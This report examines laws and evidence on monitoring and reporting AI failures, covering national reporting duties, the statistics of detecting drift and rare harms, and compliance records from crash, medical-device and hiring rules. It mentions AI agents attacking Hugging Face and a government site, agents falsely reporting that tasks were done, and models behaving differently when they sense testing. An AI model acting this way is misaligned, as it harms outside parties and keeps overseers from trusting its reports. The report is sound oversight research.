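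South Korea's rules mostly support the claim. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of systems above a computing threshold to manage risks and set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. However, Schwab and colleagues found that neither the Act nor its main decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. Separate voluntary guidelines ask financial companies to report immediately if an AI incident that could threaten the financial system has happened or may happen, including near misses. In summer 2026, the government was consulting on a further notice for the most powerful systems.

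China is harder to classify. It regulates AI through targeted rules, such as those for generative AI services, labels on AI-generated content and human-like chatbots (World Internet Conference, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, 2026). Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. This reporting duty is specific to AI, but an AI agent hacking another company wouldn't necessarily trigger it. The victim might have to report the attack under China's general cybersecurity rules, whether a person or an AI agent carried it out.

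Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, including the EU but not the United States, China or Vietnam. As of July 2026, they identified 27 provisions on reporting serious AI incidents. Only three of these specify both a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Two are in EU law, and the third is a Brazilian rule that gives courts 72 hours to report problems with generative AI. Outside the EU, they found no binding duty in force for model providers to report incidents.

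| Duty to report serious AI incidents | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Binding on at least some developers | EU (including France and Germany), California and Vietnam; New York and Illinois from January 2027 |
| Binding only in a narrow area | Brazil (courts), China (illegal content), India (some criminal content on online platforms) |
| Guidance, government purchasing rules or unfinished plans | Australia, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom |
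| None found | Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan, United Arab Emirates |

The World Internet Conference's assessment is slightly more favourable. It found that around a quarter of the 24 countries it covered had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses by the end of August 2026. However, it measured how well prepared countries were rather than whether their laws bound developers.

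A country that doesn't require developers to report AI incidents depends on their goodwill or on other countries' laws to learn about them. Australia, for example, has only non-binding guidance on reporting AI incidents. OpenAI's month-long delay in telling the government about the Medicare breach therefore probably didn't break any Australian rule on AI, even though the agent had attacked a government website.

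## Whether failures can be detected in time

A company can report only the failures it knows about, and OpenAI was slow to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The law mostly leaves companies to work out how to detect failures. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the AI Act's monitoring duty for high-risk systems and the Code of Practice both require companies to collect and analyse data, but neither specifies how to analyse it.

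How quickly a failure must be detected depends on the harm. If a hospital discovers within a month that its triage software has become less accurate, it can protect most of its future patients, but an AI agent that is about to delete a company's files has to be stopped before it deletes them.

### Testing before release

Testing before release is good at finding frequent failures. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 100 tries, a company that runs 300 tests has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the model does so once in 100,000 tries, the company needs about 300,000 tests for the same chance, and 10,000 tests would probably reveal nothing. At that rate, a model run 10 million times a day would still give about 100 harmful answers daily.

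These figures assume that the tests resemble real use, and even small differences can matter. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When the researchers calculated how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row, the same five models averaged 86%.

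Small error rates add up quickly over repeated tries. A model with an independent 99% chance of answering correctly on each try would get 16 in a row right only 85% of the time. Real errors are less random. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right on only some tries.

The errors were also hard to predict from answers to similar questions. When one of the 12 best models failed in a group of four variants, it usually failed on only one of them. A tester who tried one of the other three would have seen no problem. For a company that has to test for foreseeable failures, a correct answer to one question about nut allergies is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer the next one correctly.

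The exam doesn't show how often models fail at ordinary tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering 91% of the original questions correctly.

The results also depended on how much the models reasoned before answering. With more reasoning, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got 98% of maths and algorithm groups right on all 16 tries, up from 55%. On questions about images, it improved only from 67% to 70%. Mistakes in reading images accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, so extra reasoning won't fix most of these failures. A deployer that reduces reasoning to save money could make a system much less reliable than the one the provider tested.

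*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models show signs of recognising when they are being tested and may therefore behave differently in real use.

### Confidence scores and unfamiliar inputs

Once a system is in use, one possible warning sign is a low confidence score. A conventional classifier, such as a program that sorts scans into "tumour" and "no tumour", gives each answer a score in the form of a probability. A hospital could have a doctor check every answer that scores below 90%. This works only if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the answers with a score of 90% are correct.

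Language models generate text piece by piece and don't provide a ready-made probability for the whole answer, as *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* explains. A user can ask a model to rate its confidence, but the rating may not be much help in finding errors. *Performance of the Large Language Models*, a study based on China's nursing licence exam, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 237 questions. The model gave a confidence score of 8 or more for 165 of its 166 correct answers, but also for 67 of its 71 wrong ones. A hospital that checked only the answers scored below 8 would have checked five, found four errors and missed the other 67.

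*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found almost no relationship between models' stated confidence and their accuracy. The highest correlation for any model was 0.124, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Both studies tested models that are now old. In the 2026 exam, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures the researchers examined, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers didn't measure how often the models expressed doubt when they were right, so these figures don't show whether the doubt was a useful warning.

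A confidence score can also be high when the input is unlike anything in the training data. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* gives the example of a program that identifies tumours from their DNA. If a patient has a type of tumour that was missing from the training data, the program may still give a high confidence score to one of the types it was trained on. An alarm for unfamiliar input instead measures how much each new case differs from the training data, regardless of the confidence score. In the restaurant example, such an alarm might have flagged the first question about allergens because the developers had tested the system only on orders.

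Someone has to set the threshold for how unusual a case must be to trigger the alarm. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* tested several alarms on a program that hospitals already use to outline the liver in scans, using data from 73 sites in eight countries. To set a threshold, developers need examples of real failures, but a good program produces few of them and people have to find them by hand. The developers may need to repeat this work whenever they update the program.

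AI agents often lack such alarms. According to *Agentic genomics*, current agents that analyse genetic data will apply a tool built for healthy tissue to diseased tissue and return the results without any warning.

### Drift and the wait for outcomes

When the geriatric clinic closed, the only change for the triage software was that more frail, elderly patients arrived. It had assessed such patients before, so an alarm that examines one patient at a time might not have gone off. Drift tests look for this kind of change by comparing a batch of recent cases with earlier ones. Drift can have mundane causes. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* mentions new treatment guidelines and a switch to different laboratory hardware.

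Some drift tests need only the inputs. A test that compared patients' ages from week to week could have revealed the effect of the clinic's closure before doctors had confirmed any diagnoses. In that example, the software was as accurate as before within each age group, so a company that tracked only each group's accuracy would have seen no change.

But these tests can't detect a change in the right answer when the inputs stay the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) demonstrated this with records of 1.37 million loans. Altering the borrowers' details changed the test results, but altering only the link between those details and loan outcomes had no effect at all, because none of the tests used information about outcomes. Such tests would miss a change in how doctors classify a disease for the same reason.

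Input tests can also flag harmless changes. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every test of one common type found a statistically significant change, but none of the changes mattered in practice.

A company usually needs to compare a system's answers with later outcomes to find out whether the system has become less accurate. Banks may wait 30 to 180 days to learn whether a payment was fraudulent, and one to three years to learn whether a borrower repaid a loan. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated the effect of such delays. When outcomes were available immediately, an alarm based on them went off soon after accuracy began to fall, but with delays of months or years, which are realistic in mental health care, it never went off before the simulation ended.

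The company also needs enough outcomes. Suppose a program's error rate rises from 5% to 7%. A company that checks 100 cases before the change and 100 afterwards might find five errors and then seven, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The number of cases it needs in each period is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new error rates. The 7.85 reflects two choices about how reliable the test should be. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size, which statisticians call 80% *power*, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. For a rise from 5% to 7%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1126 ÷ 0.0004, or about 2,200 cases in each period.

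| Rise in error rate | Cases with known outcomes needed in each period | Time to collect them at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 7% to 13% | 390 | 4 days |
| 5% to 7% | 2,200 | 22 days |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 23 days |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 235 days |

The first row matches the triage software, which missed 7% of urgent cases before the clinic closed and 13% afterwards. Only urgent cases count, so a hospital that sees ten a day would need 39 days to collect enough. A company that sells the software to 20 similar hospitals could collect enough in about two days by pooling their records, but only if the same change had affected them all. If only one hospital's patients had changed, pooling would hide the problem.

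Detecting a failure takes time to collect enough cases, in addition to the wait for their outcomes. Suppose a lender decides 100 applications a day and learns after a year whether each decision was right. If its error rate rose from 5% to 7%, it would need almost 13 months to detect the rise. By then it would have made about 770 more wrong decisions than at the old rate.

Checking more often helps detect failures sooner, but it also produces more false alarms. A company that runs a separate test every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It can require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but then it will need more cases to detect a real problem.

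Companies can detect failures sooner by paying people to check a sample of a system's answers. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses systems that report healthy-looking X-rays without a radiologist, and suggests that radiologists could re-read a random sample of these scans. If 0.5% of the scans were not normal, re-reading 1,000 of them would reveal about five errors. According to the article, reports of harm are not enough on their own, because people seldom report problems with medical devices.

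AI can do some of the checking. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that combines many AI judgements with a few human ones. Suppose an AI judge finds errors in 4% of 10,000 answers. People check a random 500 of these answers and find errors in 6%, while the AI judge found errors in 4.5% of the same 500. The judge's figure for the sample was 1.5 percentage points too low, so the company adds 1.5 points to the overall 4% and estimates an error rate of 5.5%. The method saves labour, but it still needs people who can recognise a wrong answer.

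### Why most alerts can be false

Automated classifiers that screen a system's inputs and outputs can stop some failures before they do harm. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) evaluates such monitors by their *miss rate*, the share of harmful runs they fail to flag, and their *false alarm rate*, the share of harmless runs they flag.

Suppose an AI service handles 10 million runs a day and one in 100,000 is harmful, or 100 a day. A detector that catches 95% of the harmful runs produces 95 true alerts a day. If it also flags 0.1% of the harmless runs, it produces about 10,000 false alerts a day, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real.

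When harmful runs are very rare, most of a detector's alerts can be false even if it catches 95% of harmful runs and wrongly flags only one harmless run in 1,000. Overlooking this effect is called the *base-rate fallacy*. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) takes it into account by calculating how many alerts would be correct if 8% of cases were harmful. At that rate, almost 99% of the alerts from the detector in this example would be correct. A monitor's performance in a test with many harmful cases is therefore a poor guide to how many of its alerts will be false in ordinary use.

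If a person needed five minutes to check each alert, the company would need about 105 full-time reviewers for 10,100 alerts a day. It could first pass the alerts through a slower, more careful classifier. If that classifier kept 90% of the true alerts and only 2% of the false ones, about 285 alerts would remain, and roughly 30% of them would be real. Six people could check those 285 in about half a working day, but the company would miss 14 or 15 harmful runs a day instead of five.

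The company could also do without human reviewers and pause every flagged run until the user confirms it. This would interrupt one harmless run in 1,000, which may be acceptable if it prevents most accidental deletions. It wouldn't help much against a user who wants to cause harm, because that user would confirm the run. It also wouldn't be enough for a failure that could kill thousands of people, because five harmful runs a day would still get through.

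Some failures are much more common than one in 100,000, which makes them easier to monitor. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied AI agents that wrongly report having completed a task. A simple statistical program that flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs found 72% of these false reports. The best AI judge in the study, which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, found only 13% when it flagged the same number of runs. Half of the program's flags were correct, compared with fewer than one in 100 for a one-in-100,000 failure, mainly because about 7% of the runs in this test ended in a false report of success.

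No classifier can recognise a harm that doesn't show up in the data it reads. A hiring program's logs may look normal even if it unfairly rejects thousands of applicants. Sidhu and colleagues note that providers and deployers may be unable to detect harms that are spread thinly over many people, and may learn of them only through reports from those people.

### What monitoring finds in practice

The best data on who finds failures come from one company, Microsoft. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents that the company recorded between June 2020 and February 2024. People such as engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the incidents in its generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. Automated monitors found the rest. False alarms made up 11.0% of the incidents that monitors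 reported in the AI services, compared with 3.8% in the other services.

This is partly because the services were new. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and many of the monitors had been adapted from tools for other kinds of software. Monitoring may therefore have improved since 2024.

Detection also depends on the kind of failure. One of Microsoft's monitors raises an alarm if more than 4% of requests to a service fail within an hour. It counts error messages, so it can't detect a well-written wrong answer. Chen and colleagues looked more closely at severe incidents and found that about half were slowdowns or partial outages and 36% were failed deployments, such as a customer's model that didn't start. Only 14.5% involved bad output or faulty content filters, and users often had to report the bad output themselves. Monitors probably detected a smaller share of these failures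 than the 61.7% they detected overall.

For Rao and colleagues' report, published in March 2026, the American standards agency NIST held three workshops with over 250 participants in total and reviewed 87 papers. The report divides monitoring into six areas:

- whether the system still works as intended
- whether the service stays available
- how people interact with it
- whether it is secure
- whether it complies with the law
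- how it affects society on a large scale

Participants said they had no trusted standards to monitor against, and one said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." They often lacked a baseline record of normal performance and reliable correct answers for comparison. They also found drift hard to detect. When a system runs on many machines, its logs may be scattered across them, and reading users' conversations to find failures can violate their privacy.

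NIST collected opinions and did not measure how often monitoring fails. Its report also deals mainly with generative AI, where a question can have many acceptable answers. Triage software is easier to monitor because doctors eventually make a diagnosis that the company can compare with the software's ranking.

There is little evidence about which monitoring tools work. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, of which 78 presented a monitoring method or tool. Forty-five of the 78 included no formal evaluation, 24 reported only offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluated the monitoring in a live system. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from outside academic research, including claims by companies that sell the tools. The untested tools may work well, but a hospital that wants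 to buy one has little evidence to judge it by, and a regulator would struggle to say which tools a careful company should use.

In *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (2026), the lawyer Ian Gauci concludes from the NIST report that the AI Act requires more than companies can do. He wants harmonised standards and clearer guidance on monitoring plans. The postponement of the EU's high-risk rules leaves some time to write both.

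### The study of 480 public incidents

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) analysed 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database and found that companies' own monitoring had detected only 24 of them, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the rest. In 77.1% of the incidents, the study found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires.

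These numbers are weak evidence about how well companies monitor their systems. Mumtaz and colleagues used software to search the incident reports for keywords and combined the results with other information in the database. Many of these reports are news stories. A journalist who writes about a man wrongly arrested because of facial recognition may never ask whether the software company tracked its error rate, so the study may find no evidence of monitoring even if the company monitored carefully. A company can also mention its monitoring in a press statement without doing much of it. Mumtaz and colleagues didn't check their coding against the judgement of legal experts, but they suggest doing so in future work.

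The database also includes only incidents that became public, so it leaves out failures that nobody has noticed. If a company fixes a fault before anyone outside finds out, the incident will probably not appear there either, which means the true share of failures that companies detect themselves is probably higher than 5%. Mengesha and colleagues add that databases built from news reports contain too many sudden, dramatic events and too few slow, widespread harms.

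The 77.1% figure also does not measure how many companies broke the law. The EU adopted the AI Act only in 2024, and its monitoring duty probably still has no practical effect, so most of the companies in the sample had no such duty when their systems failed.

The study's most striking comparison is partly circular and rests on small numbers. Mumtaz and colleagues rated companies as fully or partly compliant with the EU's monitoring rule in 21 of the 24 incidents (87.5%) that the companies had detected themselves, but in only 24 of the other 456 (5.3%). They call internal monitoring "a strong indicator of better compliance", but their score for that rule counts how an incident was detected as evidence of compliance, so companies scored higher partly because they had detected the failure themselves.

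Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and biased towards public incidents, and they warn that companies with internal monitoring may be better run in other ways too. Their finding that outsiders uncover most of the failures that become public is still plausible. To learn how many failures companies catch themselves, researchers would need the companies' own records, including the near misses that current reporting laws mostly leave out.

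## Whether companies obey monitoring and reporting duties

A company that detects a failure may still report it late, vaguely or not at all. The EU's main duties for high-risk systems haven't started, so nobody knows how well companies will obey them. But American carmakers have had to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021, makers of medical devices have had to report malfunctions for decades, and employers in New York City have needed bias audits for some hiring software since 2023. Frontier AI developers have had such duties for a much shorter time.

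### Crashes involving automated driving

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems or automated driving systems. Driver-assistance systems can steer and brake but need the driver to pay attention throughout, while automated driving systems do all the driving in at least some conditions.

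The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), requires a company to report a crash within five days if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. The company doesn't have to decide whether its software was to blame. It also can't wait to check the facts, because the five days begin when it hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a customer's complaint.

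The 30-second rule covers crashes that a company might prefer not to report. Tesla's safety statistics count a crash as involving Full Self-Driving (FSD), its most advanced driver-assistance system, only if FSD was on at impact or in the five seconds before it, according to Senator Markey's office. If a driver takes control from FSD ten seconds before a fatal crash, Tesla has to report the crash to NHTSA, but its statistics exclude it.

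NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. It dropped a one-day reporting deadline for some crashes, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains, and companies no longer have to report a crash involving driver assistance just because a car needed towing. A fall in reports after that date therefore wouldn't necessarily mean fewer crashes. The penalties are still much larger than SB 53's, at up to $27,874 per violation per day and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

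The clearest breach involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. The next day, Cruise gave NHTSA a video of the whole event but left the dragging out of its written report. It also left the dragging out of its ten-day report, and first described it in a report on 3 November.

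Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million, submit a plan to improve its reporting, and update the agency on its operations every 90 days. The order doesn't explain the amount, but it is close to today's maximum daily penalty multiplied by the combined 54 days for which the two reports were incomplete (31 and 23 days). Cruise also added missing details to its reports on four less serious crashes. That November it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for giving federal investigators a false report.

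NHTSA could prove what Cruise had left out because it had the video, but it has less evidence in Tesla's case. NHTSA (2025) opened an inquiry that August after noticing that many of Tesla's reports concerned crashes from months earlier. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. In a September letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (NHTSA, 2025), the agency listed 123 suspect reports and asked when Tesla first learned of each crash, since the reporting deadline depends on that date. The agency did not conclude in the letter that Tesla broke the order.

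Those 123 reports equal about 3% of all the crashes Tesla had reported by September 2026, but they include only crashes that Tesla eventually reported. NHTSA also asked about crashes that customers described in complaints or warranty claims and that Tesla may never have reported.

In a separate investigation into crashes in glare and other poor visibility, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that limits in Tesla's data and labelling had prevented the company from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Tesla did not report one fatal November 2023 crash until June 2024. If Tesla reported poorly because its monitoring didn't identify some crashes as reportable, a larger fine for late reports would help only if it led Tesla to improve that monitoring.

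The public learns little even from the reports that Tesla files on time. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, calculates that Tesla files about 85% of all driver-assistance reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, and withholds the crash description in 99.9% of them. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. The order allows companies to claim the description is confidential, so withholding it isn't necessarily a breach. NHTSA can still read it. Lambert also thinks Tesla's customers drive more miles with these systems than anyone else's, so the 85% doesn't show that Tesla's systems are more dangerous.

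### Medical devices

US law requires medical device makers to report deaths, serious injuries, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. The last category covers many near misses, which SB 53 and the EU AI Act mostly leave out. Makers usually have 30 days to report, or five if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines 943 such reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. A system that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a blood glucose monitor (275) account for 63% of them. The article states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but in its own table the four product types with the most reports account for only 82%.

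These two products aren't necessarily the most dangerous. Babic and colleagues point out that their makers may be more diligent about reporting. If so, judging devices by the number of reports makes an honest company look worse than one that leaves problems unreported.

Many reports also lack basic facts, more often for AI devices than for medical devices in general:

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on medical devices in general |
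|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The manufacturer isn't always at fault. One customer refused to help the maker of the glucose monitor investigate. Other reports are misleading even though the company filled in the form. The database classifies two events as deaths, but in both cases the patient's family had told the company of a death with no apparent link to the device.

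The reporting categories also suit broken hardware better than AI. Babic and colleagues find that drift and poor performance in particular patient groups don't fit the FDA's usual definition of a malfunction. If triage software gradually became worse at ranking elderly patients, a hospital might never see an event that looked like a malfunction.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched for 903 AI devices in the FDA's database and in safety notices from 18 European countries. They found nothing about 826 of them. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices, and 22 of those 43 appeared in neither source. The absence of reports is therefore weak evidence that a device is safe, although a manufacturer can recall a device because of a fault it found before anyone was affected, and a search by product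 name can miss some reports.

Studies differ on how many reports there are. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 events for 36 devices, while a review cited in Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026) found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025. The studies cover different devices and years, and the relevant reports are hard to find. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains that the naming system for medical devices has no codes for AI, so researchers have to do much of the sorting by hand.

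A rise in reports is just as hard to interpret. The FDA received eight reports about a navigation system for sinus surgery in the roughly three years before its maker added AI, and has received at least 100 since, according to Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. These reports are unconfirmed, and without knowing how many operations used the system, nobody can tell whether problems became more common, let alone whether AI caused them.

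Doctors and nurses often see device failures before the manufacturer does, but they seldom report them. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys covering all kinds of medical devices and found that about 45% of health workers had encountered an adverse event involving a device, but only 17% had ever reported one. According to *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024*, health facilities supply only about 0.5% of the reports in the FDA's database and voluntary reporters about 0.7%. The FDA therefore depends almost entirely on companies hearing about failures and choosing to report them.

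### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a test before use instead of reports afterwards. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), employers may use an automated hiring tool only if it was audited for bias within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice. The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no published audit may therefore be breaking the law, have no such tool, or have decided that its tool doesn't count. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" because an outsider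 can't tell which explanation applies.

The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. Nearly all found that the tool selected the compared groups at fairly similar rates, with the lower rate at least 80% of the higher. Employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

In December 2025 the New York state comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The state's auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The official compliance rate therefore depended heavily on how thoroughly inspectors checked.

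The department had particular trouble finding violations when employers didn't disclose that they used AI, according to the comptroller's announcement, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department also did little checking on its own initiative and handled complaints inconsistently. If the city waits for complaints, it will receive few, because rejected applicants can't complain about software they don't know exists. The department has promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations.

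### Frontier developers

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own safety plans. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its plan required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model couldn't do (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI admitted that the plan's wording was "ambiguous", which makes a breach harder to prove.

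A second, more specific accusation came in September. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, sets risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company promised to assign every new model a tier in each category. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra don't mention these tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project alleges at least three violations during the year.

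OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies. It published evaluations under an older plan, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra's cyber risk "critical", the highest level, but that plan has no category for loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, which would answer part of the accusation. A missing loss-of-control assessment would be harder to defend, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

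The Midas Project could make these accusations because the safety plans and system cards are public. Incident reports under SB 53 are confidential, and California has not yet published its first summary of them, so the public doesn't know how many reports developers have filed. Even a total of zero would be hard to interpret, because the state has said that the attack on Hugging Face didn't have to be reported.

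The public can also report critical safety incidents to the state, according to the law firm O'Melveny, but few people are in a position to notice one. Employees are much more likely to know about an incident, but late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for its whistleblower protections, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, infers in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects them to have checked whether their models carry systemic risk, drafted the required documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code of Practice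 or found another way to comply. Providers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55.

The AI Office's requests show what it wants to know, but not yet whether companies have obeyed the Act. The office can fine a provider that ignores a request or gives misleading answers, so it has more leverage than a watchdog reading system cards. It has also set up tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a channel for companies that build products on other companies' models. For example, a company that sells a medical chatbot may notice dangerous answers that the model's developer never sees.

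### What makes evasion harder

Companies have less room to dispute a duty when its trigger is clear. A company can't plausibly deny that an airbag went off, but a frontier developer can argue that a model's deception didn't materially increase the risk of catastrophe, and an employer in New York can decide that its software only assists a recruiter. This is probably one reason NHTSA's crash-reporting order has produced thousands of reports while few employers have published audits. Another may be that the order covers far fewer companies, which the agency can name and contact directly.

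Monitoring and reporting duties also work better when someone outside the company can see what happened. A car crash may leave police records, damaged vehicles and witnesses. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. But a patient whom triage software ranks too low may never learn that the software contributed to the delay.

Outside evidence helps only if an inspector uses it. NHTSA found Tesla's suspect reports by checking how long after each crash they arrived, which a regulator could easily automate. New York State auditors didn't need a new law to find many more possible violations than the city had. Ziosi and colleagues say that how California sorts incident information is one of the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

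There is less evidence on whether protecting people who report encourages reporting. Engineers will probably report more if they can't lose their jobs for it, but none of these studies compares companies with and without such protection. The study of Israel's medical reporting system suggests that unclear procedures and ignorance of the rules also discourage health workers from reporting. A simple form might therefore help as much as stronger legal protection.

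### Estimating what companies don't report

The number of reports a regulator receives doesn't measure compliance. A carmaker that files 80 reports might have had 80 reportable crashes or 800. To estimate how many crashes went unreported, researchers need a second list of crashes from an independent source.

Suppose police records show 100 reportable crashes involving the same carmaker's system, and 60 of them match the company's 80 reports. The company has reported 60% of the crashes the police know about. If it also reported 60% of the crashes they don't know about, the true total is about 133 (80 ÷ 0.6). The two lists contain 120 different crashes, so about 13 are on neither list.

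The method works only if being on one list doesn't make a crash more likely to be on the other. But both the police and the manufacturer are more likely to learn of a fatal crash than a minor one. The estimated total is then too low, so the company appears to report a larger share of its crashes than it does.

Lambert matches Tesla's reports with news stories to identify crashes the company has described only vaguely. A study of compliance would instead start with the news stories or police records and check which of the crashes Tesla had reported. Researchers could similarly compare hospital records with device reports, although *From model failure to system harm* warns that the existing reports can't give a reliable rate of harm from AI devices. Frontier models have no comparable outside records. If an agent's escape harms nobody outside the company, the only records of it may be the developer's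 own logs.

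## What such duties achieve and what they cost

A company could file every report on time and still sell a dangerous product. Nobody has yet measured whether preventive duties reduce harm from AI. The EU's main rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet, and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year.

Counting incidents before and after a law takes effect wouldn't show whether the law reduced harm. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the count depends on how often AI does harm, how many people use it, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. They looked for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of cases rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Some of the 2025 entries describe many cases at once, including one based on an OpenAI statement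 about its users, so the rise doesn't mean that chatbots became thousands of times more dangerous in a year. By this measure, though, a safety law that took effect in January 2025 would have appeared to fail badly.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn against treating this lack of evidence as a reason to wait. They point out that demands for better evidence helped delay rules on tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They argue that the first AI rules should produce evidence. For now, the best studies come from other fields, where researchers could compare similar firms with and without a duty.

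### Workplace inspections

California's workplace safety agency randomly selects some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the agency hadn't inspected. Inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4%, with a plausible range of 2% to 18%, and reduced the cost of injuries by 26%. The inspected firms didn't lose jobs or sales, and were no more likely to close.

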